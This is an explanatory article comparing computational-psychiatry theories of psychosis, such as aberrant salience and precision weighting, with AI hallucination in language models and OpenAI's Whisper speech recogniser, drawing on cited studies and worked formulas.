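# Computational psychiatry applied to AI: hallucination, delusion and "AI psychiatry"

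## How computational psychiatry explains psychosis

Computational psychiatry uses mathematical models of learning, inference and decision-making to study mental disorders. Researchers treat the brain as an organ that estimates the state of the world from unreliable signals and chooses actions based on those estimates, and they try to explain symptoms as faults in these calculations. One of their main subjects is psychosis, which involves delusions and hallucinations and occurs in schizophrenia and some other illnesses. Some researchers have since used explanations from the field to account for the false statements that AI systems make confidently, and a few propose an "AI psychiatry" that would describe, diagnose and correct problems in AI models.

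Some terms mean different things in psychiatry and AI. In a person, a hallucination is a perception without a corresponding external stimulus, such as a voice in a silent room. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite contrary evidence. Confabulation is filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intent to deceive. An AI hallucination is fluent model output that is false or that the input does not support. It need not involve anything like perception, which is one reason some writers prefer to call it confabulation.

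A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in very large amounts of text. It answers a question one token at a time, drawing on its parameters (the numbers set by training) and its context (the prompt and whatever it has already written). AI psychiatry is the study and correction of troubling behaviour in such models, using methods adapted from psychiatry. It differs from AI psychosis, a press term for delusions in people who use chatbots.

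### What models add to diagnosis

Psychiatrists diagnose by symptoms, which are listed in manuals such as the American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Clinicians who follow the same list tend to reach the same diagnosis. But Adams, Huys and Roiser (2015) point out in *Computational Psychiatry* that even when clinicians agree on a diagnosis, it may not correspond to any single biological or psychological condition, and it may not predict how the illness will progress or which treatment will help.

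Montague, Dolan and colleagues (2012), in *Computational psychiatry*, described the same problem as an explanatory gap. Drugs act on receptors, patients complain of moods and beliefs, and psychiatry had very little to connect the two. The drugs' success made the gap easy to tolerate, because a drug that relieves symptoms is useful even if nobody can explain why it works.

Montague and colleagues proposed filling the gap with computational models, which they distinguished from biophysical ones. A biophysical model reproduces the physical behaviour of cells and circuits. With a computational model, the researcher starts from a problem the brain has to solve, works out what a good solution would be, and looks for where a patient's behaviour departs from it. They wanted psychiatry to use both, but had the most hope for two families of computational models: reinforcement learning, the mathematics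 of learning from reward and punishment, and game theory, the mathematics of interaction between rational agents.

Montague and colleagues use depression as an example of reinforcement learning. Animals that have met rewards or punishments they could not control later fail to explore a new place or try to escape from it. The researchers explain this "learned helplessness" by a prior, which is what a system expects before it takes in the present evidence. On their account, the animal has wrongly come to expect that its actions change little. Given that expectation, passivity is reasonable, because exploring is only worth the effort if actions can bring about good outcomes.

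Their example from game theory was a study of autism that used the stag hunt, a game in which two players can trap a valuable stag together or each catch a less valuable rabbit alone. Yoshida and colleagues had people play it with a computer partner and estimated from each person's moves how far they were reasoning about the partner's beliefs. A model of a player with a fixed strategy fitted 12 of the autistic players better, and a model of a player who reasons about the partner fitted the other 5 better. The players who fitted the fixed strategy also scored higher on two clinical scales for autism. The sample was tiny, but the study shows how the method can add to a diagnosis by measuring a specific difference between people who share it. Montague and colleagues called this computational phenotyping. They expected it to supplement the existing diagnoses and acknowledged that nobody had yet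 tried it on a large scale.

### Aberrant salience

The best-known account of psychosis in this tradition predates the name of the field and originally contained no equations. In *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience*, Kapur (2003) tried to answer patients who ask how a chemical imbalance leads to delusions. The chemical is dopamine, one of the brain's messengers. Drugs that release it, such as amphetamine, can bring on psychosis after repeated use. All antipsychotics block its action, and brain scans had shown that psychotic patients make and release more of it than other people do.

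Kapur argues that dopamine normally marks events as significant. It turns the brain's neutral record of a stimulus into something attractive or aversive, which catches attention and drives action. Salience in this sense has more to do with wanting than with liking, since drugs that block dopamine change the drive to obtain food or sex without obviously changing the pleasure of either.

The brain normally releases dopamine in response to significant events. On this theory, in the period before psychosis it releases dopamine at the wrong times, and whatever the person happens to see or think at that moment seems significant when it isn't. Kapur called this aberrant salience. One patient recalled being "fascinated by the little insignificant things around me". Everyone has such experiences, but in this period they persist for days or even years, and the person becomes perplexed and anxious and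 looks for an explanation.

The delusion is the person's explanation for these strange experiences. It brings relief because the experiences now make sense, and the person then looks for confirmation in strangers' glances and newspaper headlines. Since people build their explanations from what they know, the same chemical fault produces different beliefs in different places. Kapur contrasts a patient in Africa who blames a shaman with one in Toronto who blames the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Hallucinations arise more directly, when the brain's own representations of percepts and memories become too salient. Depending on how salient these become, a patient may experience them as thoughts, as their own voice, or as someone else's.

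In Kapur's account, antipsychotics dampen salience but do not change the belief itself. This explains why patients improve over weeks even though the drugs reach a steady level of receptor blockade within days. One of the first things patients report is that the belief no longer bothers them so much. With the chemical drive reduced, new aberrant saliences are less likely to form, and the patient can gradually work through the old ones. Many never give up the belief entirely. If they stop the drug, the dysregulated dopamine release returns and makes the same ideas salient again, so a patient who once feared "police from the 52nd division" will probably fear them again. As the theory predicts, the drugs also dampen ordinary desires.

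Kapur limited the theory to how psychotic symptoms arise once the dopamine system malfunctions. It does not explain why people develop schizophrenia or why patients also suffer from lasting apathy and poor concentration.

### Testing the theory

To test aberrant salience, researchers need a measure of how strongly events register. Many have used the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that someone received and the reward that they expected. Adams, Huys and Roiser write it, with the rule for learning from it, as follows:

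δ = r + V(next state) − V(present state)

new V(present state) = old V(present state) + ε × δ

Here δ is the prediction error, r is the reward just received, V is the future reward the person expects from a given situation, and ε is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose someone expects a reward of 0.5 from a cue and receives 1, and the trial then ends, so the next state has a value of 0. The error is 0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.4 the value of the cue rises to 0.7.

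Experiments on animals have linked bursts of dopamine to this error, which gives aberrant salience a mathematical form. If nothing follows a neutral cue with a value of 0, the true error is 0 and there is nothing to learn. But if a stray burst of dopamine acts as an error of 0.5, the cue's value rises to 0.2, and the cue starts to seem important even though nothing followed it. Kapur preferred a broader view of dopamine because reward prediction accounts poorly for unpleasant events, so tests of this kind bear more directly on the mathematical version than on his original one.

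The results of one brain-imaging study do not fit the theory well. In *Are delusions and/or referentiality associated with aberrant reward prediction error (RPE) signaling?*, García-León, Fuentes-Claramonte and colleagues (2025) scanned 78 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 43 healthy people while they chose between pairs of pictures. In half of the pairs, one picture paid a 10-cent coin on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and participants had 16 trials to learn which was better. The researchers fitted a learning model to the choices, calculated the prediction error on every trial, and looked for brain regions whose activity followed it. Patients chose the better picture less often than the healthy group, but their learning rates did not differ reliably (0.39 on average against 0.45), and the brain responses of the two groups were nearly alike. Among the patients,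 those with more severe delusions had weaker prediction-error responses in the caudate nucleus, the thalamus and parts of the frontal cortex, whereas the theory appears to predict stronger ones.

All of these patients were taking antipsychotics, which should dampen the signal in question, and the more severely ill may have been on higher doses. A wider analysis by Radua and colleagues pooled 23 imaging studies of how the ventral striatum, a region central to reward, responds to cues that promise money. *The Salience Theory of Delusions* (McKenna, 2017) reports that the response was weaker than in healthy people in every study, with pooled effect sizes of 0.50 on the left and 0.70 on the right. Medication is a less likely explanation for this pattern, because some of the studies included unmedicated patients or people who were only at risk of psychosis.

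McKenna sees one way the theory could still be right. Imaging studies usually measure the response to a reward cue minus the response to a neutral cue. If neutral cues provoke too much activity in patients, the subtraction will make their reward response look small even when it is normal. A study of 13 patients and 12 healthy people found that the patients' midbrain response was stronger to neutral events and weaker to reward, but McKenna calls this no more than a hint.

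A behavioural task, the Salience Attribution Test, directly measures the response to irrelevant features. Players earn money by responding quickly after a cue that varies in colour and form. One of these features, say colour, predicts the reward, with money available on 87.5% of trials with blue cues and 12.5% of trials with red ones. Form predicts nothing, because animals and household objects are each rewarded half the time. A player who still rates animals as luckier than objects shows aberrant salience. In *Are persistent delusions in schizophrenia associated with aberrant salience?*, Abboud, Roiser and colleagues (2016) cite earlier work that found raised scores in people at high risk of psychosis, with a large effect (0.93 standard deviations). They gave the test to 18 medicated patients whose delusions had resisted treatment and to 31 healthy people. The patients scored 10.2 on the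 ratings and the healthy group 12.5, a difference easily explained by chance. The patients' reaction times did show more aberrant salience than the healthy group's in the first half of the test, but not in the second.

These results might be compatible if salience is abnormal while a delusion is forming and the belief later persists without the abnormal salience. Kapur's theory allows for this, since patients build the belief into their wider view of the world. But a study of 18 patients could only have detected a large effect, and the finding does not establish that sequence.

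The theory also faces logical objections. McKenna accepts that someone who finds false significance in many things would feel that newspaper headlines refer to them, but it is much less clear why the explanation they settle on is so often fantastic. Some patients also develop delusions without any earlier period of strange significance. Adams, Huys and Roiser add that an excess of motivation seems to describe mania better than schizophrenia, in which psychosis is often frightening.

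### Precision

A different group of theories starts from perception. Friston (2022), in *Computational psychiatry*, describes hallucinations and delusions as false positives, in which the brain infers that something is there when it is not. Whether the brain makes this error depends on how much weight it gives to what it expects and to what it senses.

The measure of that weight is precision, the confidence given to a prior or to evidence. Formally it is the inverse of the variance, so a narrow spread of likely values means high precision. When the prior and the evidence both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the best estimate after combining them, the posterior mean, is an average weighted by precision:

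posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + evidence precision × evidence) / (prior precision + evidence precision)

In a hypothetical example, a person in a silent room expects to hear a voice. Silence is coded as 0 and a voice as 1, and the person reports a voice whenever the posterior mean is above 0.5.

| Prior precision | Evidence precision | Posterior mean | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | silence |
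| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | voice |
| 16 | 4 | 0.8 | voice |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | voice |

In the first row, the sensory evidence outweighs the expectation, and the person correctly hears nothing. In the third row, the evidence is just as good, but a very strong expectation produces a false voice. In the last row, the expectation is as modest as in the first, but very weak evidence produces the same false voice. The posterior mean depends only on the ratio of the two precisions, so one report of a voice is not enough to tell whether the prior was too strong or the evidence too weak. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the expectation or the quality of the sound and see how the reports shift.

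The formula also covers the opposite case, in which the evidence gets too much weight. Suppose the prior mean is 0, for "nothing is wrong", and a random flicker in the senses has the value 1. With a precision of 4 for the prior and 1 for the evidence, the posterior mean is 0.2 and the person ignores the flicker. If the precision of the evidence rises to 16, the posterior mean becomes 0.8 and the person believes that something is wrong, even though the flicker is the same noise as before.

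*The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) illustrates how a whole system of beliefs can grow from such an error. A car's temperature warning light is too sensitive and flashes at the slightest fluctuation. The driver takes the car to a garage, where the mechanics find no fault, but the light keeps flashing. The driver suspects that the mechanics have missed something, and then begins to doubt the guidebook that recommended them. Each step is reasonable for someone who trusts the light, but the driver sounds slightly paranoid to anyone who has not seen it flashing.

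Adams, Huys and Roiser give a similar example with coloured beads. One jar holds 85% green beads and 15% red, and another holds the reverse. An experimenter draws 25 beads out of sight and may switch jars along the way. In the sequence they give, someone who knows the proportions would infer two switches and attribute the other odd-coloured beads to chance. If the experimenter lies and says the proportions are 99.9% and 0.1%, the same person should infer eight switches, one for every change of colour. They reason as well as before, but they treat each bead as more precise evidence than it is.

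### From faulty precision to symptoms

Adams and colleagues place this arithmetic within a theory of the brain called predictive coding. Higher regions of the cortex send predictions to lower ones, which send back prediction errors, the differences between those predictions and what the senses delivered. Each error counts in proportion to its precision. The authors propose that the brain sets precision by adjusting the gain of the nerve cells that carry the errors, meaning how strongly those cells respond to a given input. Dopamine and the NMDA receptor both affect this gain, and many researchers think the receptor works poorly in schizophrenia. Ketamine, a drug that blocks the receptor, reproduces many of the milder abnormalities of the illness in healthy people.

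The simulations all introduced the same fault, a loss of precision at the higher levels relative to the senses, and reproduced several features of schizophrenia. One is an unusual response to surprise. A healthy brain reacts strongly to an odd tone in a run of identical ones. If predictions carry little weight, every tone is somewhat surprising and the odd one stands out less, which is what recordings from patients show. The same fault can explain why patients' eyes lag behind a target that moves predictably but follow an unexpected change in its motion better than other people's do.

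Sometimes the fault makes perception more accurate. Most people see the hollow inside of a mask as a normal face, because they have a strong prior that faces bulge outwards. Patients with schizophrenia are more likely to see that the mask is hollow. Results like this are useful to the theory because a general decline in mental ability would not predict them.

The explanation of voices depends on sensory attenuation, in which the brain turns down sensations caused by a person's own actions. When healthy people try to match a force by pressing with a finger, they press too hard, because their own push feels weaker than it is. Patients make less of this mistake. Adams and colleagues suggest that a similar failure of attenuation affects inner speech. If the brain does not turn down the consequences of silently talking to oneself, the words feel as strong as sensations from outside, and the patient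 may attribute them to another speaker. Friston explains that attenuation is also needed to begin a movement, because the brain has to briefly disregard signals that the body is still. Adams and colleagues therefore count catatonia, in which patients may stop moving altogether, as an expression of faulty precision.

Delusions develop in two steps. First, sensory errors carry too much precision, and the patient forms a belief that would explain them, much as the driver did. Then the precision of that belief rises to compensate, which makes it resistant to argument. The first step alone would not explain why delusions can last for decades. As Adams, Huys and Roiser observe, if high-level beliefs carry little precision, a new one should be abandoned as quickly as it was formed. They suggest that excess dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, may stabilise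 thought and behaviour that would otherwise be erratic, but also make them rigid. They also note that social isolation and acute stress, which both raise dopamine, would be expected to make the world seem less stable, and this is hard to square with the proposal that dopamine makes decisions more stable.

The simulations show that faulty precision would be enough to produce these abnormalities, but not that patients have the fault. That is hard to establish because the theory allows precision to be too low at one level of the brain and too high at another, or to change as the illness develops. Researchers also disagree about the direction of the main error. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (Shaw, Sumner and Berndt, 2026) attributes psychosis to priors that are too strong.

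Adams, Huys and Roiser also raise the possibility that the original fault lies in the priors themselves rather than in precision, and that damage to the frontal cortex or the hippocampus could cause it. The prior mean in the formula would then be wrong whatever its precision. Giving expectations less weight would help such a brain, and a treatment that restored their precision would strengthen false expectations.

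## Comparing AI errors with psychiatric symptoms

Chatbots sometimes invent facts, and speech recognisers sometimes write down words that nobody said. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues argue in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) that these errors resemble two different psychiatric symptoms. They liken a chatbot's inventions to confabulation, because the model fills a gap in what it has learned with something plausible. They think "hallucination" suits a speech recogniser's errors better, because the recogniser receives a sound and produces words that do not match it. Neither system perceives anything, so they limit the comparison to behaviour.

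### Invented facts as confabulation

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for calling language models' errors "confabulation". They object that "hallucination" implies a sensory experience, and therefore consciousness, while "confabulation" implies neither. People who confabulate reconstruct events from existing knowledge and expectations, which Smith and colleagues consider closer to what a language model does. They admit that fewer people know the word.

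They also extend the comparison to anatomy. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere of the brain, which leaves the more literal and overconfident left hemisphere dominant. They suggest that a person who checks a model's output plays the role of the right hemisphere. They offer this as a metaphor, and it explains little, since nothing in a language model corresponds to the damaged hemisphere.

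De Boer and colleagues note that misleading wording can trigger errors in both people and language models. Eyewitnesses who hear that two cars "smashed" into each other may later remember broken glass that wasn't there. Language models are likewise more likely to give false answers when a question contains a false assumption, as when a user asks why vaccines cause autism. The gaps differ in that the patient has lost track of events in their own life, while the model's training data lacked a fact or its parameters failed to encode it. De Boer and colleagues also exclude cases in which a model repeats an error from its training data, because such a model is simply misinformed.

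Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use a narrower definition. They count an answer as a confabulation only if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Researchers can test for this by repeating the question. But this definition differs from the psychiatric one, which concerns a patient's memory and what the patient believes about it.

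### Words in silence

The best-documented case of a speech recogniser inventing text is OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it twice in the spring of 2023 and looked for passages that changed between runs. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in one run and one about dipping sticks in egg wash in the other.

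About 1.4% of the transcriptions contained AI hallucinations. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses probably explain part of the difference, since 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group.

De Boer and colleagues find that AI hallucinations, like the voices that patients hear, can be threatening and repetitive and can switch languages. However, the parallel in content is weak. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinations harmful, but that figure includes invented names and relationships, and phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", which probably come from online videos in the training data. De Boer and colleagues say that 19% involved physical violence or death, but in Koenecke and colleagues' study that figure also covers sexual innuendo and stereotypes.

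The more useful parallel is that both kinds of error become more likely when the signal is poor. De Boer and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of auditory hallucinations rose by 2% for each decibel of hearing loss, or about 80% over 30 decibels. Whisper has an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, a language model that writes text from the encoder's output. Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that when the sound carries little evidence of speech, the decoder falls back on its prior and writes fluent text anyway. This matches the case in the precision formula where an ordinary expectation outweighs very weak evidence.

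It may not be the whole explanation, because a silent recording is good evidence that nobody spoke. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that the encoder's activations contain information that distinguishes recordings that trigger hallucinations from those that do not. By adjusting those activations, they reduced the hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33% in Whisper large-v3. The decoder may therefore be giving too little weight to evidence that the network already has.

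Koenecke and colleagues believed that the problem was specific to OpenAI. By December 2023, after an update, Whisper still invented text on only 12 of the 187 recordings where it had previously done so, and five rival services invented nothing on any of the 187. The comparison favoured the rivals because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, also found AI hallucinations only in Whisper, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases came from speakers with aphasia. Their transcripts date from October 2023, however, and newer work finds hallucinations in other systems too. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of difficult audio in which people marked the recognisers' errors, reports hallucination rates between 21.4% and 43.8% for every model tested. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026),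 which presents a recogniser for whispered speech, reports that two other recent systems, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25.2% of recordings that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for the new recogniser.

Published hallucination rates for the same model also vary widely, depending on which sounds are tested and what counts as output. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3 on non-speech audio. Zolkepli found that the model wrote words for 89.9% of non-speech sounds and 61.9% of silent clips, and that both figures rose to 100% if a lone full stop counted as output.

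Zolkepli's attempts to fix the problem help explain its cause. A Malay version of Whisper, whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training, wrote words on only 16.7% of silent clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that someone had really spoken, against 69.8% for large-v3, because it had become less likely to write anything at all. Zolkepli then trained models on both audio without speech and recordings of a synthetic voice saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best of these models wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. In terms of the precision formula, the Malay version had acquired a stronger prior for silence, while Zolkepli's model made better use of the evidence.

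### Temperature and dopamine

Some comparisons go further and match a part of the model to a part of the brain. One candidate is temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. The model gives each possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

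T is the temperature. Suppose that only two answers are possible, with scores of 2 and 0.

| Temperature | Leading answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% |

De Boer and colleagues compare a model's temperature with dopamine. Dopamine alters the gain of nerve cells, which changes how well a network separates signal from noise. A high temperature makes output more varied but increases the risk of error, and too much dopamine may similarly increase the risk of false alarms. They call the analogy "functional rather than mechanistic" because temperature is a single number, while dopamine acts on several types of receptor and its effects differ between brain regions.

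The precision theory of psychosis concerns the balance between expectation and evidence. Temperature cannot alter that balance, because it acts only after the network has combined the two into a score. Lowering the temperature helps only if the leading answer is correct. If that answer is wrong, going from a temperature of 2 to 0.5 raises the frequency of the error from 73% to 98%. A temperature of 0.5 applied to the bell-shaped posterior of the precision formula would double its precision but leave its mean unchanged. Someone whose posterior mean of 0.8 led them to report a voice in a silent room would still report it, with more confidence.

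Zolkepli's results fit this argument. Whisper always chose the most probable token in those tests, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero, but it still produced words for most of the silent clips. If temperature worked like dopamine, this setting should have suppressed the symptom as far as possible.

### Attention and salience

Attention, which a language model uses to draw information from earlier tokens, looks like a natural counterpart to salience. For each token, the network scores how relevant each earlier token is, turns the scores into weights with the same softmax function, and takes a weighted average of the information from those tokens. If an irrelevant word gets a large weight, the answer can go wrong, much as a patient may build an explanation around an insignificant event.

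But Kapur's salience is motivational, and people learn it from reward and punishment. An attention weight only determines how much information passes from one position in the text to another. The network calculates new weights for every token in many attention heads at once, and a large weight in one head may have little effect on the output. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during a conversation, so a stray signal cannot train the model to treat a neutral cue as valuable, as a burst of dopamine supposedly does in the brain.

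Reinforcement learning during training is a closer match, since reward does change the model's parameters. A model could learn to favour an irrelevant feature of its answers if graders rewarded it. Even then, the learning process would be working properly and the fault would lie in the reward. Researchers could test for this directly by giving a model a version of the Salience Attribution Test and measuring whether its choices follow the irrelevant feature. De Boer and colleagues report no such experiment, and mention salience only as part of the explanation for human hallucinations.

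### When a model treats its own output as evidence

The parallel with delusion is better developed. *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 paper by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, examines sequence models such as language models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it. It shows that such a model can draw false conclusions about the world if it treats its own output like information from outside.

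Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

P(prize in 1 | chose 1) = P(chose 1 | prize in 1) × P(prize in 1) / P(chose 1) = 1 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

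The model now assigns a probability of 1 to finding the prize, based on its own random choice. This would be correct if the expert had chosen, because the expert's choice depends on where the prize is. The model's choice does not, so the probability should have stayed at 0.5. Ortega and colleagues treat the model's choice as an intervention, written do(chose 1), which can affect what happens next but is not evidence about what was already true.

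In a longer example, the model has 20 turns on a machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert whom the model imitates picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run, the model pulled arm 3 on 19 of the 20 turns, although it was the wrong arm and paid out only five times. Each losing turn should have cut the odds that arm 3 was best, relative to any one other arm, to a third of their previous value. But the model also counted its own choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplied those odds by six, so each losing turn doubled them. This is delusion-like in a fairly exact sense, since the model becomes more confident in a false conclusion as evidence against it accumulates. When the researchers treated past choices as interventions, all three of the runs they show ended on the best arm.

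The same thing can happen with text. People usually write a date of birth because they know it or have looked it up, so a date in human writing is evidence that it is correct. Suppose a chatbot has no information about someone's birthday and produces "3 July" by chance. If it treats its own words as the same kind of evidence, the rest of its answer will assume the date is correct. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's chatbot that keeps bringing up cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it and said tacos.

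The corresponding ability in people is source monitoring, or keeping track of whether a thought or memory came from oneself or from outside. De Boer and colleagues note that failures of source monitoring contribute to both hallucinations and confabulations. Ortega and colleagues draw a parallel with the copy of each movement command that the brain sends to its sensory system, which may be why people cannot tickle themselves. This mechanism resembles the sensory attenuation that may fail when patients hear voices.

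The parallel is incomplete, though. A patient who hears a voice is wrong about who is speaking. The model in these examples may have an accurate record of which words are its own, and many chatbots' contexts mark them, but it infers too much from those words. The problem also arises only when a hidden fact influenced the expert's behaviour, and it largely disappears if the model's other observations reveal that fact. Ortega and colleagues' evidence comes from toy problems and an invented conversation, so it shows how such delusions can arise, but not how common they are in chatbots that people use.

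They also propose a remedy in which the model makes its own choices during training, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and training corrects the model's prediction of the expert. This requires an expert who knows the hidden fact. Recordings of past behaviour are not enough, because they do not show what the expert would have done after the model's choice.

### Errors that training produces

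The strongest objection to the psychiatric comparison is that AI hallucinations can arise without any malfunction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain these errors as a result of ordinary training and remark that they differ fundamentally from human perceptual experience.

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, in which a model learns to match the distribution of text in a large collection. They relate generating statements to the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements in a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors. A good model rarely makes spelling mistakes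 because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, since birthdays follow no pattern.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should give false birthdays at least 20% of the time, even if every statement in the data is true. *PhantomBench* (2026) calls it well established that models fabricate more about rarer concepts, and finds that they behave similarly when asked about concepts that do not exist.

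The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things are true. Ordinary pretraining encourages calibration. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a poor match for human text.

Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and an error or abstention earns none, guessing scores 0.3 on average and abstaining scores 0. With a 3-point penalty for errors, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining is better. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right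 is above t, so a 3-point penalty sets the threshold at 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state such a threshold in their instructions.

None of this makes AI hallucinations unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid them by answering a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. By contrast, Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, proposes that hallucinations are inherent in any intelligence, human or artificial, that predicts from incomplete information. An earlier proof holds that every language model must fail on infinitely many inputs, but Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, show that the probability of meeting one of those inputs can be made as small as one likes, given suitable algorithms and enough good training data.

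The psychiatric comparison is difficult because a symptom is normally a departure from healthy function, whereas a well-trained model should be expected to invent a birthday when it lacks the fact and its training has rewarded guessing. In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the related point that a language model's true and false statements come from the same statistical process. His further claim that models do not know truth from falsehood is too strong, since Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal activations help predict whether its answers are accurate.

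Defenders of the comparison can reply that computational psychiatry also explains symptoms as results of reasonable inference, as in the examples of the oversensitive warning light and learned helplessness. De Boer and colleagues attribute errors in both brains and machines to a distorted balance between expectation and evidence. An error that follows from normal inference may therefore still have a psychiatric explanation.

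But a psychiatric explanation also needs a healthy standard for judging which setting is abnormal. For a language model, the nearest equivalent may be its state after pretraining, before any later training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results for OpenAI's GPT-4 in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. That change could help explain overconfidence, but it cannot explain why models invent birthdays, because the well-calibrated pretrained model invents them too.

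## Experiments on expectation and evidence in people and models

If a brain gives its expectations too much weight, it should sometimes perceive what it expects when nothing is there. Psychologists test this by teaching people to expect a sound and then leaving it out. AI researchers now run a similar test on models that accept images and text, by asking about a picture without supplying one.

### Hearing an expected tone

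Experimenters have used learning to induce hallucinations since at least the 1940s, with widely varying results. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one early study that produced no hallucinations and a later one in which up to 95% of participants had at least one.

The best-known modern version comes from Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. The researchers first measured how loud a tone had to be for each participant to detect it in white noise. Participants then saw a checkerboard and listened for the tone. Early in the experiment, the checkerboard usually came with a tone at that threshold, so people learned to expect the two together. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the checkerboard came more and more often with a quieter tone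 or with none. Participants pressed a button to say whether they had heard a tone, and held it down longer if they were more confident. The researchers counted a report of a tone when there was none as a conditioned hallucination.

The four groups separated hearing voices from being ill. Fifteen people had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness without voices, 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and 15 had neither. All four groups sometimes reported hearing tones that had not been played. According to Undark (2025), the rate was up to 35% among people who heard voices and between 5% and 10% among the others. Voice-hearers were also more confident in their false reports, and those with a diagnosis made them as often as those without. Brain scans suggested that participants were doing more than guessing, because regions that respond to real tones were more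 active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence.

Powers and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each person's answers. One of its parameters, ν, is the weight given to the expectation relative to the sound, much like the ratio of the two precisions in the precision formula. ν was higher in people who heard voices, whether or not they were ill.

People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to notice that the link between checkerboard and tone had become unreliable. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a strong prior that such links stay fixed or a weak prior about how much the world changes.

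The study had only 59 participants, but *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (Martin, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies that also found more conditioned hallucinations and a greater reliance on priors in people who hallucinate in daily life. It is harder to show that the training changes what people hear and not just what they are willing to report. In an early experiment that Fry and colleagues describe, participants learned that they would keep their jobs only if they judged colours accurately. They reported more conditioned hallucinations than people in a similar study without the threat, but nobody could tell whether they saw anything different.

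### Strong priors or weak ones

These results conflict with the account that psychosis comes from expectations with too little precision. Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018) treat this account as standard in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*. Some of the evidence for it directly concerns hallucinations. In patients with schizophrenia, more severe hallucinations are associated with a failure to dampen the brain's response to predictable touch. In another study, patients who hallucinated had weaker responses in the auditory cortex when speech was unexpectedly present or absent. However, *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* describes the evidence linking hallucinations to failed predictions of one's own speech as "by no means" consistent.

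By contrast, Sterzer and colleagues cite a study in which patients with more severe hallucinations relied more on prior expectations when judging sounds. Amphetamine produced the same bias. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that both accounts could be right. The auditory system may have a strong prior for speech, which turns noise into words, while a failure to predict one's own inner speech makes those words seem to come from someone else. Different faults at different levels of the brain could also reconcile the findings, but they warn that a theory able to explain everything would be of little use.

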